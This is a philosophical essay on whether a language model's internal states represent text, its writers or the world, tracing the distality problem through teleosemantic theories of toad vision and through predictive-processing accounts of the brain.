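# Whether prediction training makes model states about text or about the world

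## What does it mean for a model's states to be about text or about the world?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers make one by adjusting an artificial neural network until it predicts well how passages continue in an enormous collection of human writing. Most of that writing is about things other than text, such as cities, illnesses, football matches and people. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether the network's internal states are about the words alone, the people who wrote them, or the things the words describe. The answer determines what a model has got wrong when it makes a mistake. It also determines whether "the model represents Warsaw as the capital of Poland" is literally true or only a loose description of how the model uses the word "Warsaw".

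### Training, states, probes and interventions

Language models take in and put out tokens, which are words or parts of words. The phrase "statistical relationship", in an example from Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, might break into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". In next-token prediction the model receives the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

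P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after "To be or not to", might give the highest probability to "be". A training algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. This first and longest stage is called pretraining. Chatbots then go through fine-tuning, which is further training on data such as human ratings of their answers. Fine-tuning may or may not change what their states are about.

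The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the pattern of activation inside the network changes from text to text. Below, "state" means such a pattern. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and successive layers revise the vector using the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can come to carry information about the class.

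Researchers can't tell what information a state carries by looking at its numbers, so they train a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to predict some property from the states. Millière and Buckner explain the method with grammatical number. The researcher runs sentences with known singular or plural subjects through the model, records the states at one layer, trains the probe to tell the two kinds apart, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy suggests that the states carry the information, but it does not show that the model uses it, since a state can contain information that doesn't affect the output. To test for use, the researcher intervenes by changing the state directly and observing what happens. If removing only the information about number produces verbs that no longer agree with their subjects, the model was relying on that information.

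In an intervention study that Williams discusses, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave a model a prompt that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers the model added a specific vector to its state, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added this vector to states in other contexts. A state that would have led to "China" now led to "Beijing", and one that would have led to "Somalia" now led to "Mogadishu". Often the right city only rose in the model's ranking without coming first, and in 37% of cases adding the vector had no effect. Still, the vector clearly helps the model get from countries to capitals. The experiment leaves open whether it concerns the capitals themselves or only their names.

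### The chain from a fact to a predicted token

Warsaw is the capital of Poland. People learn this, mostly from other people, and come to believe it. Some of them write sentences that depend on the belief, and developers gather the sentences into a corpus that shapes the model's weights. When the finished model meets the words "The capital of Poland is", it enters a certain state, and that state leads to a high probability for "Warsaw". In short:

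fact → writer's belief → text → model state → predicted token

The state could be about any of three things in the causal chain that produced it. The closest is the text, or more exactly its co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often particular tokens appear near each other. Next are the writers who produced the text, with their beliefs, aims and styles. The furthest are the things the writers describe, in this case a country and its seat of government.

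A long chain of intermediaries between a model and the world does not by itself prevent the model's states from being about the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony, diagrams, instruments and books, and that human language reflects the world because its users live in it. They grant that a text-trained model, unlike any animal, depends entirely on such indirect sources. Williams is more doubtful about the indirect link because people constantly talk about absent, past, possible, false and fictional things, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is anywhere near the speaker. This objection is arguably stronger for passing events than for lasting facts, since a large body of text will still reflect the fact that coconuts grow on palms, even if few uses of the word occur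 near a coconut.

A harder problem is that the three candidates usually vary together. Where most writers are well informed and sincere, a state that tracks the facts will also track the writers' beliefs and the statistics of their words, so evidence for one reading is evidence for all of them. In Williams's example, the similarities among a model's states for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" mirror, to some degree, the similarities among the colours. But people's use of colour words may have much the same structure, so the match with the colours could be a by-product of a match with the words. Only cases where the candidates diverge can distinguish them. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the name of its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja. A state that tracks capitals should differ from one that tracks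 word frequencies in these cases.

The situation a text describes may not be actual, so we need to distinguish states about described situations from states about the actual world. A model predicting the next page of a detective story would do well to track where the body is, even though the body doesn't exist. A state that did so would be about more than word frequencies, but it would match nothing in the actual world. Similarly, if a newspaper mistakenly places an earthquake in the wrong town, a state that follows the report is accurate about the situation described but inaccurate about the earthquake. Evidence that a model tracks described situations is therefore not yet evidence that its states are about the actual world.

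### Content and the possibility of error

Philosophers call what a state is about its content. The content determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. Many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to representation, and an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows why. Joan glimpses a small fox and believes that she sees a cat. If a state were about whatever causes it, Joan's state would be about cats or small foxes, and she would have made no mistake. Every error would likewise become a correct representation of some either-or category. A usable theory of content has to imply that Joan's state is about cats only.

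Williams gives a case of this kind for language models, in which Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Before the news spreads, most people still complete the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does the model, which has not been retrained. Its answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but as good as before if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because the statistics of human writing have hardly changed. Williams describes the case in terms of tasks, but the same point applies to the state behind the answer, which is mistaken if it is about Poland and correct if it is about what people write.

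The model's weights, state and output are the same on both readings, so a probe would return the same result. The example also doesn't distinguish a state about what writers believe from one about the words they write, since people here both believe and write "Warsaw". Suppose instead that everyone hears of the move but keeps writing "Warsaw" from habit. The state would then be mistaken if it were about what writers believe, but still correct if it were about the distribution of their words.

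The model's history may decide between these readings even if its present condition cannot. History-based theories of content, of which the main family is teleosemantics, take this approach. In teleosemantics, the content of a state depends on its function, which is usually understood as the past effect that explains why selection kept it. The selecting process can be evolution, but several theorists also admit learning. Something can have a function it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that has the function of secreting melatonin even when damage prevents it from secreting any. In the same way, if a state has the function of occurring when cats are present but a fox triggers it, that counts as an error. For a language model, the relevant history is its training, and the question is whether that training favoured certain states for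 matching the words, the writers or the things described. Theories of this family already face a version of this difficulty in animal perception, called the distality problem.

Recent authors disagree. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) concludes that the states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that fine-tuning for factual accuracy can select states because they carry information about the world. They add, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may be enough in some restricted domains, such as board games.

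Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have states with content in this sense without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a reason to keep these topics separate. Accounts of how people grasp or understand meanings typically presuppose states with content, and theories of content try to explain those more basic states. Conversely, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system could have understanding without having states directed at the world.

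### The octopus, Sutskever and Sutton

The best-known argument that text-trained models learn only about text is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus finds the cable and listens in. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting patterns, and it gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers A in B's place, imitating B's replies. When A telegraphs about coconuts, A is referring to the fruit, but the octopus has never connected the signal with the fruit. Bender and Koller conclude that it does not know what the messages mean.

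Williams notes that their argument is strictly about understanding language, though it raises a parallel challenge about content. Williams adds that the argument is strongest if causal or informational links to things are the only possible source of content. Some philosophers reject that assumption and appeal to structure. They hold that a system's internal states may be about things in the world, even without direct contact with them, if the relations among the states mirror the relations among those things and the system's success depends on the mirroring.

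Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, defended a much more generous view when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a system that learns by predicting human text could ever surpass human performance. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," Sutskever replied, meaning the reality that gave rise to the token. He accepted that the model learns statistics, but argued that to compress them it has to understand what in the world produces them. He thought people's thoughts, feelings and ideas could all be deduced from next-token prediction too, so his claim covers the writers as well as the things they write about.

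In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel made a similar suggestion to Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from the rewards that follow their actions. Patel suggested that a model must build a model of the world to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed, saying that language models mimic people, who do have a model of the world. "They have the ability to predict what a person would say," but not to predict what will happen. He added that the setup contains no ground truth, because a model that says something in conversation gets no feedback on whether it was the right thing to say, whereas someone who predicts an event can wait and see whether it occurs. Patel objected that next-token prediction does involve predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. For Sutton, however, the next token is what the model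 should say, not how the world responds to what it says.

Patel and Sutton each seem to be partly right. Patel's objection is sound in that pretraining does contain a ground truth, the token that the writer actually produced. But this is a truth about the text, and Sutton's better point is that no step of pretraining checks a sentence against the events it reports. It does not follow that the model's internal states are only about text or people. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a system only predicts tokens because its developers trained it to predict them. Predicting what a well-informed person will say about Poland may be easiest for a system that has the facts about Poland somewhere inside it.

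Sutskever's argument depends on how accurate predictions must be to count as predicting "well", and on there being no easier way to reach that accuracy. Williams describes two mechanisms that could produce the same answer. A pretrained model might link "Poland" to "Warsaw" directly, through the statistics of the two classes of words, with no intermediate step involving capitals. Or it might first represent which city is the capital of which country and then work out what this particular text is likely to say. If a model of the second sort were asked to continue a passage by someone with poor geography, it could start from the true capital and adjust its prediction toward the mistake that writer would probably make.

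## How far out does a representation reach if its history fixes its content?

Philosophers usually discuss the distality problem with simple animals, because biologists know a good deal about what their neurons respond to and why evolution kept them. The standard example, which Garson uses in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, is a toad. Its midbrain contains a cluster of neurons, the T5(2) cells, that fire when a worm moves past and generally set off prey-catching. It seems natural to say that the firing means "there's a worm". But the worm affects the cells only through a series of intermediaries:

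worm → reflected light → image on the retina → activity in the optic nerve → T5(2) firing

Causes near the left end are distal, or far from the state they lead to, and causes near the right end are proximal. The distality problem is to explain why the firing is about the worm rather than, say, the worm-shaped image on the retina.

The history of selection doesn't obviously settle how far out a representation reaches. Toads whose cells fired at worms ate better and left more offspring, so selection favoured a mechanism that responds to worms. But the mechanism did this by responding to worm-shaped retinal images, and selection favoured that response too. Balthazar notes in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that Karen Neander, one of the main theorists in this area, accepted that if selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favours the system for doing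 both. Fitness doesn't settle the question either. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, cites Manolo Martínez's mathematical demonstration that an animal does equally well whichever link in the causal chain its state represents.

The choice affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose an experimenter projects a worm-shaped patch of light onto the toad's retina when nothing is in front of the toad. The firing is mistaken if it is about a worm, but accurate if it is about the retinal image. Fred Dretske raised the same difficulty with ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. The internal magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions,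 but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

We could perhaps accept that bacteria represent nothing, but it is much harder to accept this of human vision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance, not a stream of light or a pattern of firing in the retina, because otherwise they wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it.

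A different question is which property the toad attributes to the object. The T5(2) firing might mean that there is a worm, that there is food, or that something small and elongated is moving along its long axis. Garson calls this the "vertical" problem and the distality problem the "horizontal" one. Two people can agree that the firing is about the object in front of the toad and still disagree about which of these it means. The two problems are hard to separate in practice, since most solutions to the horizontal problem also imply an answer to the vertical one.

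### Why the strongest statistical link does not pick out the worm

Theories that make no use of history face the same difficulty. If a state were about whatever causes it, the toad's firing would be about the worm, the light, the image and the optic nerve all at once. Several theorists have therefore proposed that a state is about the one thing it has the strongest statistical connection with. This proposal picks out a single thing, but usually the wrong one. Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* gives the example of neurons in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. These neurons fire when a face is present, but their firing normally depends even more closely on activity at an earlier stage of visual processing, so the proposal implies that they represent that activity rather than faces.

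Artiga and Sebastián argue that the theory should not exclude all causes inside the brain, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body. The exclusion would also still allow proximal causes outside the brain, such as the light that reaches the eye.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine how general the problem is. They consider theories that determine a state's content using only its possible causes and the probabilities that connect them, and test these theories on the distality problem and the disjunction problem. The disjunction problem, which Joan's fox illustrated, concerns alternatives at the same point in the causal chain. In Roche and Sober's version, both dogs and distant foxes cause a certain belief, and a theory must imply that the belief is about dogs alone.

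Two simple rules show why it is hard to solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. Let B be the occurrence of the belief and X a possible content. The first rule assigns the belief the X with the highest Pr(X | B), the probability of X given the belief. It fails the disjunction test because every dog is also a dog-or-fox, so the broader content is always at least as probable. It can pass the distality test. A dog produces different retinal images on different occasions, so given the belief, the presence of a dog may be more probable than any one image. Even then, as Roche and Sober point out, the dog may be no more probable than the whole disjunction of images.

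The second rule chooses the X with the highest Pr(B | X), the probability of the belief given X. It can pass the disjunction test, because the probability of the belief given dog-or-fox is an average of its probabilities given each animal, and dogs alone may score higher. But averaging also makes the rule fail the distality test. If a worm can affect the toad's cells only by way of an image, then

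Pr(firing | worm) = Pr(firing | image) × Pr(image | worm) + Pr(firing | no image) × Pr(no image | worm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worm produces the right image 90% of the time, and that the cells fire in 95% of cases with the image and 1% of cases without it. The probability of firing is then about 86% given a worm, compared with 95% given the image. The probability given a worm is a weighted average of the firing rates with and without the image, so it can't exceed the rate with the image as long as that rate is the larger of the two.

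Roche and Sober test seven distinct basic theories of this kind and 240 combinations of them. Some solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both. A theory that uses the ordinary statistical correlation coefficient also fails on distality. These failures are serious because a theory passes the test if it gives the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities. The result does not affect theories that add something to the probabilities. Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding function, since a state may have the function of representing something distal even though it correlates better with something proximal. This can't be the whole answer, because the toad's mechanism seems to have both a distal and a proximal function. Each solution below adds a further condition or locates the relevant function elsewhere.

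### Dretske on several routes to the same thing

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske conceded that there is no principled way to settle how far out a representation reaches for a creature with only one way of detecting something. His solution starts with a creature that has at least two. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce the same internal state. The state is about the snake, which is common to both kinds of occasion, and not about the image or the sound, because each can produce the state without the other.

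They also share a proximal feature, though, since each involves either a snake-shaped image or a rattling sound. Dretske answered by requiring that the creature be able to learn new signs. If the rat can learn to associate a smell with rattlesnakes, and later something else, then no fixed list of stimuli will describe what triggers the state throughout the rat's life, and the snake is the only thing that stays the same.

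Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list is complete and the state could be about everything on it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this objection and Loewer's suggestion that Dretske might appeal to signs the animal could have learned but didn't. Garson's reply seems better. He thinks it is a mistake to look for the list, because content follows function, and no mechanism that the species shares has the function of responding to those particular stimuli. The shared mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs learning recruits.

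The requirement excludes a lot, though. If the toad's worm detector is innate and can't recruit new signs, its firing has no determinate distal content, however well the toad hunts. The same would apply to any innate part of human perception. Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement as a general condition on content, which makes room for innate representations but reopens the question of why they should be about distal things. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he still held that a state needs some form of learning behind it to have the kind of content that explains what an animal does.

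### Millikan on what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan considers the mechanism that uses a signal as well as the one that produces it. When a beaver (the producer) slaps the water with its tail, other beavers nearby (the consumers) dive for cover. Diving helped past beavers when there was danger and otherwise wasted their energy, so the splash means there is danger at that place and time. More generally, a signal's content is the condition that had to hold for past consumers to succeed in the way that led selection to keep them.

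The last qualification allows for lucky successes. In a honeybee's dance, the angle of the central run from the vertical gives the direction of nectar relative to the sun, and the run's length gives the distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mention a bee that follows a mistaken dance and happens to find nectar on the way. The bee has done its job, but not in the way that explains why bees follow dances, so the dance was still wrong.

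Producers and consumers can also be parts of a single animal. In the toad, the visual system produces the signal, and the prey-catching system, whose job is to feed the toad, consumes it. Past snaps fed the toad because there was something edible in the right place, not because there was an image on its retina. On Millikan's theory, then, the signal means roughly that there is food there now. The toad doesn't need to learn anything or have a second way of detecting worms, which is a clear advantage over Dretske's solution.

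To exclude the retinal image from the signal's content, Artiga holds the signal fixed and asks what else explains the consumer's success. Past toads needed the image to catch their food, but only because it caused the cells to fire. Once the cells have fired, the toad still needs a worm in front of it but no longer needs the image. This seems to exclude the proximal causes. Oxygen and gravity matter too, but the toad needs them whether or not the cells fire, so they are not specific to this signal.

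A more troubling objection is that the theory may place a state's content too far from what causes the state. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that no snorf are nearby, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a kimu that has never met a snorf, and couldn't recognise one, would walk eagerly into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

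Millikan accepts the consequence. She argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since a tortoise can presumably recognise something as food even though nutritional value is invisible. Neander and Peter Schulte reply that this fits badly with the science of vision. Mainstream theories hold that the visual system represents surface features such as shape and colour first, and hidden but useful properties only later, if at all. Millikan's theory implies that some simple animals represent the useful property without representing the surface features. The kimu example shows, for the distality problem, that a consumer's needs can make a state represent something well beyond the retina, and sometimes something the animal can't detect at all.

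### Neander on means and ends

Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) again ties content to the system that produces the state. To respond to something, in her sense, is to be caused by it to do something else, and a state represents what the perceptual system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. Both the worm and the retinal image meet this condition, so Neander adds a second one. If selection favoured responding to a proximal cause because this was a means of responding to a distal cause, and not the other way round, then the state is about the distal cause. The toad responds to the retinal image as a means of responding to the worm, and not the reverse, so its state represents the worm rather than the image.

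Neander's theory answers the question about properties differently from Millikan's. A toad's T5(2) cells fire in response to a piece of cardboard of the right shape moving the right way, but not in response to food of the wrong shape. The visual system is therefore sensitive to shape and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no toad ever had. Neander concludes that the firing means that something small and elongated is moving along its long axis. On this view, a toad that snaps at the cardboard has made no perceptual error, though perceptual errors can still occur in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related example of a frog with a damaged thalamus, which will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

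Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that the problem remains even for Neander's theory. In a thought experiment that Garson recounts, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads evolve to snap at the insects only when they are red, because toads need potassium. Potassium now causally affects the toad's brain through the colour, and the toad responds to the colour as a means of responding to the potassium. By Neander's condition, the toad's brain state should mean that a potassium-rich insect is present, but she holds that perceptual states represent surface features and not hidden ones.

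Garson replies that this is really the vertical problem, since the red insect and the potassium-rich insect are the same insect. That seems right. Neander's condition does at least place the content outside the toad's eye, but it places it as far out as the selected sensitivity reaches, which here is further than she wants. She would have to add a restriction or give up the claim about surface features, which was one of her main reasons for preferring her theory to Millikan's.

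### Schulte on perceptual constancy

Schulte keeps Neander's idea that content depends on what a perceptual system has the function of responding to, but he replaces the means-end condition with one about perceptual constancy. A constancy mechanism keeps a perceptual state the same when the object stays the same but the sensory input changes. A sheet of paper, for example, looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. Toads have a constancy mechanism for size. In an example from Schulte that Balthazar quotes, an object one centimetre high makes the toad's T5(2) cells fire whether it is distant, with a retinal image 2° high, or very close, with an image 32° high. These cases share the small elongated object but no single retinal pattern.

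Schulte adds two conditions. First, the content must be the most natural of the state's normal causes, where "natural" means roughly "least disjunctive". This rules out a long disjunction of retinal patterns, which would also be present every time. Second, if several equally natural causes remain, the content is the most immediate of them. Schulte's theory agrees with Neander's about the ordinary toad, and in the potassium case it gives the content "there's a red speck".

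Garson objects that Dretske had already required many different inputs to produce the same state, and that constancy is only one way of meeting this requirement. Dretske's requirement also covers states that combine several senses, and Garson finds no argument in Schulte for the narrower one. He also thinks the naturalness condition is ad hoc because nothing else in the theory motivates it, whereas Dretske could point to some animals' ability to learn new signs. Schulte rejects these criticisms in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) and argues that the Dretskean alternative is not viable, partly for empirical reasons and partly because a system's response functions would change.

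Balthazar's objection goes deeper, because it concerns how constancy mechanisms work. Imagine a white surface and a mid-grey one that reflects half as much light, both under a light of intensity 6. They send the eye light of intensities 6 and 3. If the illumination halves, these fall to 3 and 1.5. A simple constancy mechanism could still identify the white surface both times by treating the brightest region of the incoming light as white. So every successful occasion does share a proximal feature after all, namely "being the brightest region".

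The two readings diverge when the lighting is uneven. With a light of 3 on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, the eye receives 3 and 4.5, and the mechanism treats the grey surface as white. The resulting state is an illusion if it is about the surface, but accurate if it is about the brightest region. Real visual systems use far more complicated features of the light, but Balthazar argues that many leading models of colour constancy rely on the same basic strategy. The naturalness condition does not clearly help either. "Being the brightest region" is a relation, not a disjunction, and the way a surface reflects light also depends on relations between the energies of electrons and of the light that strikes them.

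More generally, an eye receives only light, so whatever a visual system does in response must depend on some feature of the light, however complicated. Constancy excludes simple proximal contents, such as an image of a particular size, but it can't exclude complicated ones without a principle like naturalness.

Balthazar adds that constancy can fix content only if the input actually varied while selection was at work. Suppose that a species has a constancy mechanism but that its ancestors always lived in the same light. One proximal pattern would then have accompanied the object on every occasion that mattered for selection, and the unused ability to cope with other patterns would make no difference to content.

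### Shea on stabilised outcomes

Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts from what a system achieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three features that characterise representational systems on his theory. First, they produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and conditions. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes only just meets this condition, and one that responds to temperature alone doesn't. Second, some kind of feedback has stabilised the outcome, whether natural selection, learning by the individual, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Third, the system produces the outcome by means of internal states that correlate with features of the environment or mirror relations among them.

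On Shea's account, content depends on which correlation explains how the system came to produce the outcome. Correlation alone doesn't select a content, because he counts one thing as carrying information about another if it makes the other more or less probable. The toad's firing does this for almost everything in the causal chain. Toads catch prey at many distances and positions because the firing correlates with prey where they snap. Its correlation with retinal images helps only because the images correlate with prey. The firing should therefore be about something like prey within reach, which is close to Millikan's answer.

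Shea gets this result without having to divide the toad into a producer and a consumer. That may be an advantage, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes point out that it is unclear whether such a division fits anything as complicated as a vertebrate brain.

The theory needs a way to say which outcome determines a state's content, and outcomes form a chain. The toad's tongue hits something, and the toad swallows it, digests it and lives to reproduce. Selection favoured all of this. The toad's state could be about moving objects if the relevant outcome is hitting one, or about food if the relevant outcome is getting nourishment. Frances Egan has argued that Shea's account contains a pragmatic element he doesn't recognise, and that contents don't explain anything on his account. If theorists' interests help decide which outcome is relevant, history doesn't fix content on its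 own.

In the toad's case, the choice of outcome mostly affects which property the state represents, because every candidate outcome involves an object outside the toad. Other systems may differ. Suppose an experimenter rewards an animal whenever it responds to a worm-shaped patch of light, whether or not a worm produced it. The state's correlation with the light is then enough to explain the animal's success, and Shea's theory gives no reason to think the state represents anything beyond the light. The theory assigns distal content only where something distal affected whether the behaviour persisted, so accounts of the brain as a predictor of its own sensory input are a difficult case.

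The five solutions ask for different things, and a system could meet one demand without meeting the others.

| Solution | What the system must have | What the toad's firing is about |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | Varied routes to the same distal thing, and the ability to learn new ones | Nothing determinate, if the detector is innate and fixed |
| Millikan | A consumer whose past success depended on a distal condition | Food at that place and time |
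| Neander | A means-end asymmetry, with responses to the proximal cause serving as a means of responding to the distal one | Something small and elongated moving along its long axis |
| Schulte | A constancy mechanism that dealt with varied input during selection | Something small and elongated moving along its long axis |
| Shea | Feedback from distal outcomes, through selection, learning or survival | Prey within reach |

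## Does a brain that predicts only its own senses represent the world?

The distality problem is especially hard for predictive processing, a theory that says the brain constantly predicts the signals from its own senses and adjusts itself when those predictions are wrong. The adjustment depends on comparing one signal in the nervous system with another, never on comparing a prediction with a tiger or a tree. Most defenders of the theory nevertheless believe that the brain represents tigers and trees. If they are right, learning to predict a proximal signal can lead to distal content, perhaps with the help of something else in the brain. A language model also learns by predicting a proximal signal, so the two cases are worth comparing.

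### Inferring a tiger from patches of light

Several things can produce the same sensory signal, and any one of them can also produce many others. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, gives the example of a brain that has to work out whether it faces a real tiger or a lifelike plush one. The brain does this with a generative model, a model of how causes in the world produce sensory signals. Researchers call these causes hidden because the brain receives only their effects.

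The brain adopts a hypothesis about the hidden cause of its sensory signals, and its generative model produces the signals that would follow if the hypothesis were true. The brain compares these with the signals that actually arrive. The difference is the prediction error, and the brain changes its hypothesis to reduce it. Over time, the brain also uses these errors to improve the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a striped orange shape in long grass, in a place where a film crew has been leaving plush tigers. The brain starts with a probability of 80% for a toy and 20% for a tiger. In any given second, a tiger moves half the time, and the wind moves a toy 2% of the time. The brain therefore gives movement a probability of only about 12%, and when the shape moves, the error is large. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of a tiger:

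Pr(tiger | movement) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86

The brain now gives further movement a probability of about 43%, so a second movement produces a smaller error than the first. In fog, the brain would treat the signals as less reliable and give the same error less weight.

In the full theory, the brain only approximates Bayes' rule, and it does so at many levels. Only the lowest level predicts input from the senses, and each higher level predicts the activity of the level directly below it. Low levels deal with details that change quickly, such as edges and colours, and high levels deal with slow regularities, such as spring following winter.

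A brain can also reduce prediction error by acting, which proponents call active inference. Someone who recognises a tiger nearby still expects, at a deeper level, not to be near one, and makes this prediction true by running away.

### What makes the hidden cause a tiger

The label "tiger" in this calculation comes from the person describing the brain. The brain has a variable that raises the probability of stripes, movement and roaring. The arithmetic would be the same whether that variable stood for the animal or for a group of sensory signals that tend to occur together.

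Jakob Hohwy, whose book *The Predictive Mind* (2013) is one of the main philosophical defences of the theory, points out that reducing prediction error increases the mutual information between states of the brain and states of the world, which is a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. This gives a reason to expect a link between the variable and tigers. As with the toad, though, it doesn't single out the distal cause, because the variable carries at least as much information about the sensory signals through which tigers affect it.

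Andy Clark, another leading proponent, who wrote *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), emphasises that generative models capture the parts of an organism's surroundings that matter for what it does and leave out much of the rest. His account therefore relates the model to the organism's actions as well as to correlations with its surroundings. Gładziejewski develops a similar idea by comparing the generative model to a map.

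A map's parts stand in relations that match the relations among places. In a generative model, according to Gładziejewski, three things should match the world: how likely each cause is to produce particular signals, how the causes affect each other over time, and how common each cause is. Matching isn't enough on its own, since a key matches a lock without representing it. Gładziejewski therefore adds that the model must guide action, must be usable ahead of or apart from current input, and must allow the organism to detect its errors. A traveller can discover that a map is wrong without seeing the city from above, by repeatedly failing to arrive. (The failures alone don't show whether the map is wrong or the traveller has mistaken their own position on it.)

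Structural resemblance faces its own distality problem, because sensory signals have a structure too. A model that predicts the signals well may match their structure without matching the structure of their causes. If stripes and roars always occurred together, the signals would be the same whether one animal produced both or the stripes produced the roars. Someone could find out which was true by covering the stripes and listening for roars. Action can therefore distinguish causal structures that passive observation cannot.

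Gładziejewski's better argument is that organisms reduce prediction error because doing so helps keep them alive, and a brain that mistakes tigers for toys will do badly in the long run. This gives a history-based theory the kind of distal outcome that Shea requires. But the argument applies more directly to the brain's general machinery than to any particular state. Evolution kept the machinery because it helped animals survive, while the state a person is in when facing a tiger took shape largely through error signals during that person's life. A history-based theory still has to explain whether the state inherits a distal function from the machinery.

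Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, also appeal to structural resemblance, but they think it has more in common with theories on which a state's content depends on its role within the system than with teleosemantics. They ask how such a system could misrepresent, and propose two measures. The first compares the brain's current probabilities for the hidden causes, q, with the probabilities p that its own generative model implies, given the input:

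D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(cause) × log [q(cause) / p(cause | input)]

In the example, a brain that has seen the movement but still gives a tiger 20% is about 1.6 bits away from what its model implies, and revising to 86% reduces the distance to zero. The brain could in principle use this first measure to correct itself. Suppose, though, that the film crew has put a motor in the toy. The distance is still zero after the revision, because the brain has drawn the right conclusion from its model, but there is no tiger. Kiefer and Hohwy's second measure covers this case by comparing the brain's hypothesis with the facts. It is the measure that matters for distal content, and it presupposes that the hypothesis is about the animal and not about the pattern of signals.

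Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?* (2017), uses Frances Egan's distinction between two kinds of content that discussions of the theory tend to conflate. A state's mathematical content is the quantity it stands for in the computation, such as the mean of a probability distribution. Its cognitive content is what that quantity concerns in the organism's surroundings, such as the distance to a tiger. Wiese argues that the mathematical description limits which cognitive contents we can sensibly assign, but that the general mathematics of predictive processing doesn't limit them much more than other models of unsupervised learning (learning without labelled answers) do. Tighter limits come from models of particular abilities, such as attention, and from what the theory adds about levels of processing. Calling something a hidden variable therefore describes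 its place in a calculation, and we need further facts to know what it is about.

### Whether the brain has a model at all

Some critics doubt that successful prediction is evidence of a model. In a 2013 commentary on Clark, Michael Anderson and Anthony Chemero objected that "prediction" is ambiguous. People's heights predict their weights in the sense that the two correlate, which requires no model of human bodies, whereas an astronomer who predicts an eclipse relies on a theory of what produces it. Evidence that neurons exploit correlations in their input supports only the first kind of prediction. The objection doesn't show that the brain lacks a model, but it does mean that the case for one has to rest on how the brain makes its predictions as well as on how good they are.

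In *Are generative models structural representations?*, Facchin (2021) finds only one argument in the literature that generative models represent by resemblance, and considers it inadequate. A mathematician can draw a generative model as a network whose links mirror the causes of sensory signals, but the drawing doesn't show that anything in the brain has the same structure. Gładziejewski himself says that how nervous tissue encodes the model's quantities is partly an open question.

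*A tale of two densities* offers a non-representational reading from the same research tradition. It argues that philosophers have confused brain-centred theories with active inference, in which the models are part of how an organism regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. On this "enactive" interpretation, a generative model describes how the organism selects its actions and is not a map that the organism consults.

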